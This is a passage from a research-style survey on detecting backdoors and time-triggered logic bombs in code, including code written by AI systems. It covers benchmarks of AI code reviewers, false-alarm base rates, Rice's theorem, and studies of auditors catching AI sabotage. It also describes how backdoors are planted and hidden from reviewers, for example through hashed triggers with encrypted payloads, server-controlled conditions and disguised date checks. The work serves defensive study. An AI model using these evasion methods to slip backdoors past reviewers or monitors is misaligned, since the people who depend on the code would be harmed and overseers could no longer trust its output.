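These are predictions based on how the methods work. The papers on TriggerScope, TSOpen, HSOMiner, Difuzer, Difuzer++ and MalFlows report tests on Android apps, but none reports a separate test on code known to come from an AI system. The nearest measured case outside Android is npm packages that check their environment, but these are ordinary malware, and the scanners that examined them were not versions of the Android trigger detectors. A direct test would plant harmful and harmless conditions in AI-written patches, keep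 the original requests, and measure how often each method could tell the two apart.

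## Tests of AI reviewers on planted backdoors

Several experiments come close to such a test by measuring how often AI systems find backdoors or other flaws planted in ordinary software. Of these, BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the company Quesma, deals most directly with hidden conditions. In it, AI agents search compiled programs without seeing the source code.

### Backdoors in compiled programs

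In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors by hand to open-source network software, such as lighttpd, a web server, and dnsmasq, which assigns addresses to the devices on a network. They compiled each program and gave it to an AI agent along with Ghidra and Radare2, two free tools that translate machine code into assembly language or rough C. To pass, the agent usually has to give the address of the function that contains the backdoor. In a few tasks, the agent gets three programs and has to say which ones contain a backdoor. Other tasks use clean programs to measure false alarms.

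The backdoors are fairly obvious to a human expert, and the published examples have guard conditions. The altered lighttpd checks each web request for an undocumented header and, if it finds one, runs its contents as a command. The altered dnsmasq does the same with option 224 in a network packet, an option the researchers made up.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, lists 33 tasks and 26 models. Harbor's *binary-audit*, a catalogue entry for running the benchmark, lists 46 tasks. The difference is probably due at least partly to the tasks based on Caddy, a web server written in Go. Grabowski and colleagues excluded Go programs because they found that the free tools could not decompile them properly. Some of the Caddy tasks contain time bombs, so it is unclear how much the published scores reflect date checks.

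| Model | Backdoors found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, extra-high effort | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2% |

The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, made a fivefold difference for GPT-5.2 Codex. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model on the page, did much worse than GPT-5.2 Codex at the same setting.

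On clean programs, the models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time. For example, Gemini 3 Pro claimed that one server would run the value of its cache-time option as a command, when the source code only checks that the value is a number. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 17% of the clean programs, and GPT-5.2 Codex, at extra-high effort, flagged none. The GPT-5.2 Codex result is encouraging but weak evidence, because even 33 clean programs without a false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. Grabowski and colleagues would want a rate below 0.001% in a practical malware detector.

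Claude Opus 4.5 found the lighttpd backdoor within five minutes. A search for suspicious text turned up nothing, so the model listed the functions imported by each of the server's 26 shared libraries and found `popen`, which runs commands. It traced the call to a function named `li_check_debug_header` and called a "debug header" function that runs commands a classic backdoor pattern. The benchmark's design calls for removing such names, but this one evidently remained in the library and helped the model.

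Claude Opus 4.6 missed the backdoor in dnsmasq even though it found the right function and identified that the function started a command shell. It attributed the shell call to dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts without checking where the command came from. Taint analysis is designed to check this. With the packet's contents as the source and the shell call as the sink, it could have reported that data from the network reaches the shell, which would have made the call harder to mistake for the legitimate feature.

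### What newer models recover from machine code

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on reverse engineering, which means finding out what a compiled program does. Its benchmark, SRE-Bench, has 19 programs averaging about 17,000 lines. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing them from scratch so that no model could recognise them from its training data. The researchers compiled the programs into 262 versions, each with six automatically graded tasks.

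Two of the five kinds of program, games and malware, are relevant to triggered backdoors. The games contain hidden behaviours that a player cannot reach through normal play, and an agent has to supply the sequence of actions that triggers each one. This is much like extracting a guard condition and then satisfying it. The malware programs do simulated damage, which the agent has to reverse without harming the user's data.

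| Model | Versions fully solved | Mean score on games (of 6) | Mean score on malware (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | No graded runs | 5.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 3.57 | 2.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26.9% | 2.69 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 2.28 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8% | 1.34 | 0.31 |

These percentages count only runs that produced a result to grade. GPT-6 Astra often refused on safety grounds, so only 181 of its 262 runs could be graded, none of them on the games. In a separate test with the developers' safeguards off and no spending limit, GPT-6 Astra fully solved the task in 88% of attempts across all 262 versions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 82%. With four attempts per version, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 99% of the versions and Claude Opus 5.5 on 98%.

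The two benchmarks use different tasks, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much models improved between them. But the best current models can do far more with machine code than BinaryAudit's results suggest. They can work out hidden conditions in a program they have never seen and produce an input that meets them.

SRE-Bench does not test whether a model can tell a backdoor from an ordinary feature. Every game contains hidden behaviours, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms on clean games, and the agent does not have to judge whether a hidden behaviour is harmful. Even though it knew to look for hidden behaviours, GPT-6 Astra failed 126 of its 1,048 attempts, and an auditor without the private grader would have to work out which attempts had failed.

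### What compilation removes and reveals

Compilation removes comments, and developers often also strip the names of functions and variables. In SRE-Bench, stripping the names lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71%. The scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 fell by 10% to 15%, and GPT-6 Astra's did not fall. Compiler optimisation, which rearranges code to make it faster, seriously hinders human analysts but hardly affected the four strongest models.

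Deliberate protection against analysis was a bigger obstacle for most models. With the rest of the build unchanged, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.69 points out of 6 on unprotected programs and 2.50 on protected ones, while Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10, but its cost per point rose by half.

The programming language also matters less than it did. Grabowski and colleagues found that Ghidra took 40 minutes to load the Go web server Caddy and still produced incorrect output, whereas the commercial tool IDA Pro loaded it in five minutes and produced usable code. In SRE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra scored higher on Go programs (5.89) than on programs in any other language, even though it had Ghidra and Radare2 but not IDA Pro.

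Android bytecode loses less than native code does, which is why PRAXIS, the AI-assisted Android detector, could search for function names such as `createFromPdu`.

Names and comments can also mislead a reviewer, because the program's author chooses them. A function called "backup" that exports customer records looks more innocent in source code than in machine code. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste et al., 2025) showed more generally that familiar-looking code can mislead language-model reviewers. Removing the names does not remove every such risk. Claude Opus 4.6's mistake with dnsmasq, for example, came from what it already knew about the program.

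The compiled program has an important advantage for review because it contains the code that will actually run. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, describe how attackers tampered with the release packages of vsFTPd, a file server, so that anyone who gave ":)" as a username got control of the machine. A reviewer who read only the project's own repository would have missed this backdoor. A compiled program can also include the code of its dependencies, though not always all of it, whereas a review of newly written source leaves that code out. The lighttpd backdoor was in a separate library, so an agent that examined only the main program would not have found it.

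None of these experiments tested the same reviewers on the same backdoors in both source and compiled form, so the size of the gap between the two is unknown, though it has certainly narrowed. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* reported in October 2026 that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the compiled programs, work that used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, from the same month, explained that the job suits AI agents because software can check the result against the original game. An agent can keep correcting its version until the two match.

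An auditor cannot check intent this way. A perfect reconstruction of the soldiers' navigation app would match the original program, because the original also requests the long route.

### Malicious code in source projects and agent skills

AI agents often adopt other people's code, and *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they notice when that code is malicious. The researchers inserted malicious code into eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples. They gave each sample to a language model as text and asked it to package the project as a tool for later use. The model passed if it recognised the danger and refused.

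The six models rarely refused. Qwen3-235B refused most often, rejecting 27 of 371 samples (7.28%), while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B refused one sample each (0.27%). When the researchers told the models to assess each project's safety first and refuse if it was unsafe, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose to 69.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 2.70% to 68.5%. The models could therefore recognise most of the malicious code but did not look for it while doing another job. A separate review step with its own instructions seems worthwhile for an AI system that installs packages as it writes a program.

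The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are probably out of date. The refusal rates also do not show how many clean projects the more cautious models would have refused. Shao and colleagues point out that malicious code may stay dormant until a trigger arrives, but their results do not separate triggered code from the rest.

Dedicated scanners have done better on agent skills. The best scanner in *MalSkillBench* caught 98.4% of the skills with injected malicious code, though it did much worse on skills whose harm lay in written instructions. But the benchmark probably contains little dormant code. Its developers generated 3,214 of the 3,944 malicious skills with a language model, and kept those with malicious code only if a monitored test run of at most six minutes confirmed the harmful behaviour. This check makes the labels reliable, but it excludes the backdoors that are hardest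 to find, such as code that waits for a date in 2027.

### A comparison without a language model

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily, a tool that uses no language model, directly on triggered backdoors in source code. Lily relies on *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many automatically varied inputs. It compares the version of the program before a change with the version after it.

For each input *x*, Lily records the kinds of request that the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. Let *P*ₒₗ𝒹(*x*) and *P*ₙₑ𝓌(*x*) be the sets of requests that the old and new versions make. Let *N* be the collection of sets that the new version produces on inputs saved from earlier rounds of fuzzing, which represent its normal behaviour. Lily flags *x* if

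*P*ₙₑ𝓌(*x*) ∉ *N* and *P*ₙₑ𝓌(*x*) ≠ *P*ₒₗ𝒹(*x*).

In the vsFTPd example, the username ":)" makes the new version open a command shell. Ordinary usernames don't open one, so the behaviour is outside *N*. The old version doesn't open a shell for ":)" either, so the change must be responsible. Lily then reports the input and the changed lines most closely connected with the behaviour. There were fewer than a dozen of these lines, even when a release changed millions.

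The researchers tested Lily on 13 real and synthetic backdoors, each in a different open-source project, and gave it ten minutes per trial. On average, it detected the backdoor in 90% of trials on single changes and 83% of trials on whole releases. It raised false alarms on 0.2% of safe changes and 4.3% of safe releases.

These figures are much better than BinaryAudit's, but unlike BinaryAudit's agents, Lily has an earlier version of the program to compare with. An auditor of an AI-written patch would have one too, so Lily's setup is closer to that kind of audit. The method depends on the fuzzer reaching the trigger, though. Lily varies the program's input but not the computer's clock, so it would probably miss a date check like the one in the billing service.

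### Ordinary flaws in proposed changes

The largest recent test of AI code reviewers used ordinary vulnerabilities. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDual*, had six AI models plant memory errors in 14 widely used C and C++ libraries. Such errors let a malicious input read or overwrite memory it should not reach. Each attacking model also had to write an exploit, an input that causes the error. An AI reviewer then examined the change without seeing the exploit and repaired whatever it found. The researchers counted an attack as caught only if the exploit no longer worked on the repaired code.

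Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the 1,088 working attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88%, and GPT-6 Sol caught 91%. Only 28 attacks got past all three. A second reviewer from another company helped considerably, since GPT-6 Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes, so it is unknown how many more of these a second reviewer would reject.

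These high rates may be partly because a checking tool can detect a memory error when the program runs. Reviewers who ran code tended to do better. In one of the three setups, Opus 4.8 caught about 70% of the attacks when it only read the code and 94% when it also ran it. Running the code may not have caused the difference, because a reviewer who already suspects a particular place is more likely to test it. But running the billing service before March 2027 would show nothing wrong, and the export would not crash the program even after that date.

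The reviewers also missed some flaws because they never looked at them. When Sonnet 5 had to check 50 to 199 changes at once, it had viewed none of the planted lines in 38% of the attacks it missed. On a set of 143 attacks, it caught 80% when it saw the full history and 90% when it saw only the altered changes and the ones that depended on them. Reviewers should miss backdoors in the same way, since a guard condition may occupy one line in a long history.

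When GPT-6 Sol missed an attack, it usually rejected the change but repaired the wrong code. Chen, Wang and colleagues studied this kind of mistake in more detail in *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026). Their benchmark, MalPR-Bench, has 89 proposed changes that introduce a vulnerability or leave one in place, and 50 harmless controls. It records separately whether a reviewer blocked the change and whether it named the right flaw.

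The researchers compared PRGuard, their own reviewer running on a DeepSeek model, with the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit on 31 of the vulnerable changes. CodeRabbit blocked 24 and named the right flaw in 16, while PRGuard blocked 22 and named the right flaw in 22. In the 14 cases where the flaw was a missing security check, each blocked nine, but CodeRabbit named the flaw in only three and PRGuard in nine. The comparison probably favours PRGuard, since it had originally discovered 12 of the 31 flaws while running on another model.

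A correct diagnosis matters just as much for backdoors. If a reviewer blocks the billing patch because of a badly handled error, the developer will fix the error handling and resubmit the patch with the export still in it. A benchmark that counted only blocked changes would record the initial block as a success.

CodeRabbit named 16 of the 24 flaws whose evidence was all in the changed files, and none of the seven that required looking at other files. PRGuard collects related code from the rest of the project before it reviews a change. Depending on the language model, it blocked four or five of the 50 harmless controls, including some changes that contained the complete fix for a vulnerability. CodeQL, a conventional static analysis tool, had rules for 21 of the 31 cases but named none of the flaws.

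### Whether context helps the reviewer

None of these experiments measures how much detection improves when a reviewer is given something like an Android manifest or the original request for a change. Chen and colleagues compared four versions of PRGuard, ranging from one that received only the changed lines to the complete system. The added material was surrounding code and notes on known kinds of flaw, not permissions, event triggers or a statement of purpose. Several inputs also changed from one version to the next, so the comparison does not show the effect of any single input.

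In SRE-Bench, agents that analyse a game receive the player's manual, which describes the game's advertised features. The manual gives them functional context, but every agent gets it, so the scores do not show whether it helps.

Two studies of tools for AI agents show that a tool's description is of little use for detecting malicious behavior without the code. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a rule-based scanner from Cisco read only the list of tools that a server advertises, with their descriptions and input formats. It flagged 15.9% of the sessions in which a tool behaved maliciously and 16.3% of the sessions in which none did, which is no better than chance. It missed changes to a tool's code because those changes did not alter the list.

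*Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a similar failure for language models. Models that judged tools from records of an agent's work, and scanners that read the tools' descriptions and code annotations, had F1 scores of at most 0.051 out of 1. The malicious tools had the same descriptions and outputs as the harmless originals, so nothing in this material distinguished them. Models that examined the tools' network traffic detected many of the attacks but also raised many false alarms.

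Both studies tested descriptions instead of code, whereas the Android detectors use the manifest alongside the code. *MalSkillBench* came closer to this by combining scanners that read code with defences that read instructions, but no combination could determine whether a skill's code fitted its instructions. A simple way to measure the benefit of context would be to give every agent in the dnsmasq task the compiled program, but only half of them the program's documentation, which does not mention option 224.

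## False alarms, base rates and the quality of test data

If backdoors are rare, nearly every program that a detector examines is harmless, and even a low false positive rate can produce many more false alarms than real finds. Suppose a detector examines *N* programs. Let *p* be the prevalence, meaning the share of programs that contain a backdoor, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. The detector flags *Npt* programs correctly and *N*(1 − *p*)*f* wrongly, so the share of its flags that are correct is

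*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

To judge a detector by *t* and *f* while ignoring *p* is to commit the base-rate fallacy.

Assume that one program in 10,000 contains a backdoor and that the detector never misses one. With TriggerScope's false positive rate of 0.38%, the share is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.0038) ≈ 2.6%.

With a rate of 17%, roughly what TSOpen had, it is about 0.06%. This result depends heavily on the prevalence, which is purely an assumption because nobody knows how often AI systems put backdoors in code.

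| Assumed prevalence | Correct flags if *f* = 0.38% | Correct flags if *f* = 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 73% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% | 0.59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.6% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.26% | 0.006% |

Perfect detection is also a generous assumption. A detector that caught only half the backdoors would roughly halve most of these figures.

### The cost in reviewers' time

A team that merges 10,000 AI-written changes would, on the middle assumption, have one backdoor to find among 38 false alarms at the lower false-alarm rate, or 1,700 at the higher one. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes on each static analysis warning. At that pace, checking every warning would take 6.5 to 13 hours at the lower rate and 284 to 567 hours at the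 higher one, or seven to 14 weeks of one person's work.

These are rough figures. Both false positive rates are for whole apps. A single change is much smaller and often contains no date check, so the rate per change could be much lower. Backdoors may also come in clusters, because every copy of a model has the same weights. A team might merge 10,000 clean changes and then dozens of backdoored ones after switching to a new model.

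A second automatic check could remove many of the false alarms. Du and colleagues tested language models on 433 of Tencent's warnings, 328 of them false. The best method combined a language model with static analysis and removed 94% to 98% of the false warnings. Every method they tested cost at most 12 cents per warning. If such a filter removed 95% of the team's 1,700 false alarms, 85 would remain, and the share of flags that were correct would rise from 0.06% to 1.2%.

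That calculation assumes the filter never discards the backdoor, but *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that coding agents used as filters can suppress real vulnerabilities. Tencent's warnings were also about errors such as dividing by zero, which a reviewer can confirm or rule out from the code alone, unlike the billing service's export.

Human reviewers also miss sabotage and raise false alarms. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones as at least 50% likely to be sabotaged. At these rates, if one assignment in 100 were sabotaged, only 1.6% of flagged assignments would be sabotaged.

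### Why published scores do not carry over

Most test sets contain a far higher proportion of malware than a detector would scan in actual use. Half the apps in PRAXIS's test of recent apps were malicious, and about 96% of its flags were correct. If only one app in 10,000 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, about 0.3% of its flags would be correct.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, called this problem spatial bias. They also described temporal bias, which arises when a detector trains on apps newer than those in its test. A random split causes this, and the training set will usually contain some member of every malware family in the test, including families that were unknown when the test apps appeared.

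Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. About 10% were malware, in line with estimates for Android at the time. Drebin's F1 score was 0.85 with random splits, but only 0.47 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years. The researchers also warn against taking harmless and malicious apps from different periods, because a classifier can then score well by recognising an app's age, for example from calls to newer Android functions.

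Newer data sets cover longer periods. *LAMDA* (2025) has more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025. Kamol and colleagues tested whether regular retraining would solve the problem by giving one detector 400 newly labelled apps each month. When it used strings from the package, its F1 score still fell from 96 on apps from 2014 to 71 on apps from 2018 to 2025. Harmless apps had changed more over the years than malware had, which is a problem for detectors such as Difuzer that learn what normal code looks like. In AI-written code, what counts as normal could change as soon as a team adopts a new model.

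Detectors built on language models seem to age better. On apps from 2017 to 2021, *MARD* kept its F1 score above 84% every year without training on labelled apps. But a language model from 2026 was probably trained on text about malware from those years, so the test may leak future information in another way. *Moirae*, which relies on running the apps, also kept its accuracy near 90%, but by 2021 it was missing about 23% of the malware. Its developers blame behaviour that appears only under a particular condition or in a particular environment.

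The labels in the test data are another weakness. Kan and colleagues, like Kamol and colleagues, count an app as harmless if none of VirusTotal's scanners flags it and as malicious if at least four do. They discard the apps in between, which make up about 9% of the AndroZoo archive by Kan and colleagues' count and probably include many of the hardest cases. A backdoor that no scanner knows about is labelled harmless, so finding it counts as a false positive, as it did when TriggerScope flagged RemoteLock. BinCtx takes its labels from users' comments, which also miss dormant code.

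*Analyzing the Unanalyzable* (Samhi, 2023) gives an example of such a mistake. While checking apps that Difuzer had flagged in the harmless set, the researchers found one that showed advertisements on nearly every screen. The flagged condition had nothing to do with the advertisements. They searched for similar apps and found eight in all, which Google removed from its store within two weeks.

*AndroTruth* (2025) takes its labels from experts' technical reports instead of from scanners. Even with these better labels, two classifiers that identify malware families did much worse when tested on later apps than with random splits.

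There are too few confirmed logic bombs to make up for these problems. TrigDB and DataBomb each contain only a few dozen malicious apps, and researchers found many of them with the kinds of detector that the collections would be used to test.

### Planted logic bombs

*TriggerZoo* addresses the shortage by creating examples. Samhi and colleagues wrote a tool, AndroBomb, that picks a random function from the part of the app developer's own code included in FlowDroid's call graph. AndroBomb then inserts one of ten kinds of condition guarding one of 14 kinds of code, adds any permissions the new code needs, and repackages the app. It succeeded on 406 of 2,000 apps, and most failures occurred during repackaging. The researchers inspected 118 of the modified apps, all of which contained the inserted code and ran.

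Researchers know where each planted bomb is, so they can count the ones a detector misses. Difuzer flagged 134 of the 230 apps with harmful code that it could analyse (58%) and 41 of the 156 with harmless code (26%). The published precision of 76.6% reflects the mix of apps in *TriggerZoo*, where harmful cases outnumber harmless ones. If one program in 10,000 had a backdoor, and Difuzer caught 58% of backdoors and flagged 3.5% of harmless apps, as it did in its original test, about one in 600 of its flags would be correct.

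A bomb inserted this way is a reasonable stand-in for malware added to someone else's app or for an AI system's edit to an existing project, but a poor one for a backdoor that an AI system designs along with the rest of the program. AndroBomb ignores what the app is for, and may have to add a permission that the app never needed. It put 381 of the 406 conditions in screens and the other 25 in background services, so none are in broadcast receivers, where MoonSms has its night-time check.

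The harmful and harmless labels also come from the template alone. Code that closes the app counts as harmful, for example, although games that avoid emulators also close themselves. *TriggerZoo* has only 14 templates, so a classifier trained on it could memorise them.

### What a fair test would need

A test on AI-written code could give a coding model ordinary requests and, for a minority of them, add a secret instruction to insert a backdoor. The same model should write both the harmless and the backdoored code, because otherwise a detector could learn to recognise a model's style instead of the backdoors. Kan and colleagues raise the same concern about apps from different years. A backdoor written on instruction may still differ from one that a model would write on its own initiative, and no test can fully rule that out.

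Each backdoor should have a harmless counterpart with a similar condition, such as a licence that expires, a price that changes on a fixed date, or a feature flag (a setting that turns part of a program on or off). The most informative pairs would have identical code but different requests, like the two versions of the billing patch. A detector given only the code cannot distinguish the two, so any improvement when it is also given the request would measure the value of context. The experiments on PRAXIS, BinCtx and PRGuard left that value unclear.

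Matched pairs are harder than everyday code, so testing only on them would overstate the false alarm rate in practice. Difuzer, for example, raised false alarms on 26% of *TriggerZoo*'s harmless conditions but 3.5% of ordinary harmless apps. The test would therefore also need a large sample of ordinary changes. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.01%, the testers would have to see no false alarms in about 30,000 harmless changes, whereas BinaryAudit has only a few dozen tasks.

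The testers would not need to reproduce the real prevalence of backdoors when testing the automatic detectors. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, a test set with 300 backdoors would need three million changes, whereas the formula needs only separate measurements of *t* and *f*. This shortcut is less safe for human reviewers. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* cautions that auditors may behave differently when they expect sabotage to be rare, so reviewers in the test should see few backdoors among many ordinary flags. The testers should record how many minutes each flag takes to review and whether the reviewer reaches the right verdict.

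### Blocking changes or ranking them

The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on whether a flag blocks a change. If it does, every false alarm delays a developer until someone clears it. For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed people who had built or run malware checks for PyPI, the Python package registry. PyPI's administrators had about 20 minutes a week for malware reports, at about a minute each, while users published about 20,000 releases a week. The administrators considered even a 0.01% false positive rate too high. A check that blocked releases would need an even lower rate than one that ran after publication. It would also need to return results within seconds and give developers a way to appeal.

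Outside researchers also scan PyPI and report what they find. According to Vu and colleagues, such a researcher might accept a false-alarm rate of 15%, because finding malware brings publicity and nobody else has to wait while she reads the warnings. Tencent, by contrast, uses static analysis as a gate, and more than three-quarters of the warnings are false. Its developers spend about an hour reading warnings for each real bug they find.

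A detector can instead rank changes so that reviewers read the most suspicious first. This may be worthwhile even if few flags are correct. Reading all 10,000 changes at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours. A detector that caught every backdoor and had TriggerScope's false positive rate would flag 39 changes, which would take about ten hours to read. Only 2.6% of those flags would be correct, but a flagged change would be about 256 times as likely to contain a backdoor as a change picked at random. With TSOpen's false positive rate, it would be about six times as likely.

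When false alarms far outnumber real detections, this advantage is roughly *t*/*f*, so it shrinks if the detector misses backdoors. On *TriggerZoo*, where every app has a planted condition, Difuzer flagged harmful cases only 2.2 times as often as harmless ones, and TSOpen 1.5 times as often. Ranking changes by these tools' output would give a reviewer little help when every change contains a date check.

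Montaruli and colleagues show how the yield of malicious packages falls further down a ranking. Their PyPI data had 216 malicious packages among about 92,000, or one in 425. They report results at several thresholds, and the differences between those results give the yield of each successive group.

| Packages, from most suspicious | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First 112 | 77 | 69% |
| Next 61 | 15 | 25% |
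| Next 788 | 88 | 11% |
| Next 8,387 | 16 | 0.2% |

At a minute per package, a reviewer would read for about nine minutes to find each malicious package in the third group and nearly nine hours to find each one in the fourth. PyPI's administrators would have to stop early, but a company that uses only a small part of the registry could go further down the ranking. Montaruli and colleagues applied the loosest of these four thresholds to 1,596 package releases that a multinational software company depended on, and it produced 46 false alarms in 37 days. No attack on those packages occurred in that time, so the trial did not test whether the looser threshold catches more attacks. In the PyPI data, 20 malicious packages ranked below all four groups.

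## Where inspecting the code alone fails

A reviewer who reads further down a ranking will find more backdoors only if the files contain enough to recognise them. Some backdoors keep the condition, the harmful code or both outside those files. Mathematics also limits what any procedure can find out about a program.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. A property of behaviour concerns what a program does when it runs, such as whether it ever returns zero. A tool can directly check properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains an if statement.

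Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program, such as the billing service, will ever send out customer records. Take any program *A* that does not send any, and any input *i*. Write a program *B* that first runs *A* on *i* and then sends the records. *B* sends them if and only if *A* finishes, so the checker's answer about *B* would tell us whether *A* ever finishes on *i*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program, so the checker cannot exist. This result applies to both TriggerScope and language models, because both are procedures that a computer carries out.

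The theorem rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right. A tool can still be right about most of the programs that people write. It can also limit its errors to false alarms by treating everything it cannot exclude as possible. It will then sometimes warn that records might reach the network when they never could. But if it reports that they cannot, the report is reliable, provided that the tool models the language and the operating system correctly.

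A tool can also report that its analysis is inconclusive, and a team can reject any code that gets this result. This is more practical for AI-written code than for an app store, because the team can tell the AI system to rewrite the code in a form the tool can analyse. Similarly, Fratantonio and colleagues argue that any static analyser can detect when an app uses techniques that hide code, and that using them would be enough to raise suspicion in the app marketplace the US Department of Defense runs for soldiers.

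The billing patch is hard to judge because the checker doesn't have the user's request. Even a perfect checker of behaviour would have this problem, so Rice's theorem is not the cause.

Other failures depend on what the file lacks.

| What the file lacks | What an auditor can still see | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A readable condition | A comparison with an unexplained value or a server's reply | Run the code with the condition forced true |
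| The harmful code | The code that loads it | Limit permissions at run time |
| A sensitive operation | A condition that changes a result | Check against an independent specification |
| A change made during the build | A compiled program that does not match its source | Reproducible builds |
| A fixed instruction | A prompt and a call to a language model | Restrict what the program can do with the answer |

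### Conditions that the file does not reveal

*Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation* (Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues, 2008) showed that a malware author could hide both a guard condition and the code behind it. The finished program contains a hash of the trigger value instead of the value itself, along with an encrypted version of the guarded code. The hash is easy to check an input against but infeasible to reverse. The decryption key depends on the trigger value, so the program can decrypt the code only when the right input arrives.

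This defeats several kinds of analysis. Symbolic execution can express the condition but cannot solve it. An analyst who reads the guarded code sees only encrypted data. If she forces the program down the guarded branch, it decrypts the code with the wrong key, tries to run the meaningless result and normally crashes.

The researchers' tool hid 87 of the 92 triggers they had identified in seven malicious Linux programs and components. Eighty of the 87 came from two of the seven, which both wait for commands sent over a network, so the result mainly applies to triggers based on remote commands, not dates.

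Dates are a poor fit for the technique. It works only on tests for an exact value, and the soldiers' navigation app tests for any date after 22 December 2016, so the technique would not apply to the app as written. Exact dates are also easy to guess. An analyst can trace the tested value back to the clock and try every date until one matches the fingerprint. If the value has |*D*| possibilities and each guess takes time τ, the search takes at most |*D*|τ. The next table assumes a billion guesses a second.

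| What the condition waits for | Possible values | Longest search |
|---|---|---|
| A date in the next 100 years | 36,525 | Under a thousandth of a second |
| A 32-bit whole number | 4.3 billion | About 4 seconds |
| Ten lower-case letters | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 39 hours |
| Fifty lower-case letters | 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ | Out of reach |

Of the 87 hidden triggers, 28 tested whole numbers, which a modern computer could probably recover within seconds each. For the other 59, which tested text, Sharif and colleagues suggest recording the network traffic that reaches an infected machine, since it may include the command once the attacker has sent one.

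Even when nobody can recover the condition, an auditor can see that the program compares a fingerprint with a stored value, then decrypts a block of data and runs it. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that careless use of their technique could make malware easier to detect. Ordinary password checks also compare fingerprints, but they don't need to decrypt program code. An auditor who found this pattern in a patch to a billing service could reject the patch without learning what the hidden code does.

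A program can also let a server decide when to run the hidden behavior. The condition is then absent from the program's code, but the program still has to check the server's reply before it acts. Fratantonio and colleagues argue that TriggerScope could detect such checks if extended to network inputs. They also point out that relying on a server makes the backdoor less reliable and less stealthy.

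The extension would probably raise many false alarms, because companies routinely use servers to turn features on and off. It would show that a server's reply controls an operation, but not when the server will send that reply. Querying the server would not establish this either, since it can respond differently to an auditor than to a customer, or change its response later. For AI-written code, it is safer to keep such settings in a file that the team reviews along with the program.

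A third possibility is that extra arithmetic disguises a readable condition, making a check for a fixed date look like an ordinary recurring check. TriggerScope might misclassify the check, but the check's expression tree would still contain every operation. Fratantonio and colleagues suggest flagging unusually large or complicated trees, since the disguise may itself be a reason to reject the program.

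### Forcing the condition

When an analysis finds a guard condition but not its purpose, an auditor can run the guarded code in an isolated environment. If she knows the condition, she can satisfy it. For the billing service, she would load made-up customer records, set the clock to 2 March 2027 and capture the network traffic, which would show the export and its destination.

If the analyst does not know how to satisfy the condition, she can override the branch. This is less reliable, because the program may hold values that could never occur on that branch and may crash before it does anything informative. Some tools reduce this problem by finding and adjusting the related values that would also have to change.

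Changing the clock can also reveal timed behaviour that nobody has located in the code. In an experiment described by Fratantonio and colleagues, Crandall and colleagues ran Windows programs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and made time appear to pass at different speeds. They detected timed behaviour in four computer worms by comparing how often a program wrote to memory with how often the clock ticked. The method would be very hard to adapt to triggers other than time.

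A test that satisfies one trigger condition may still miss the backdoor. After its trigger date, one of the malicious NuGet packages ends the program on about one database query in five. A tester who set the clock forward and made a single query would see nothing wrong 80% of the time. She would need 14 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, because the chance of seeing none in *n* queries is 0.8ⁿ. In Sharp7Extend, commands to the equipment start failing only after the program has run for 30 to 90 minutes, which is longer than many automated tests last.

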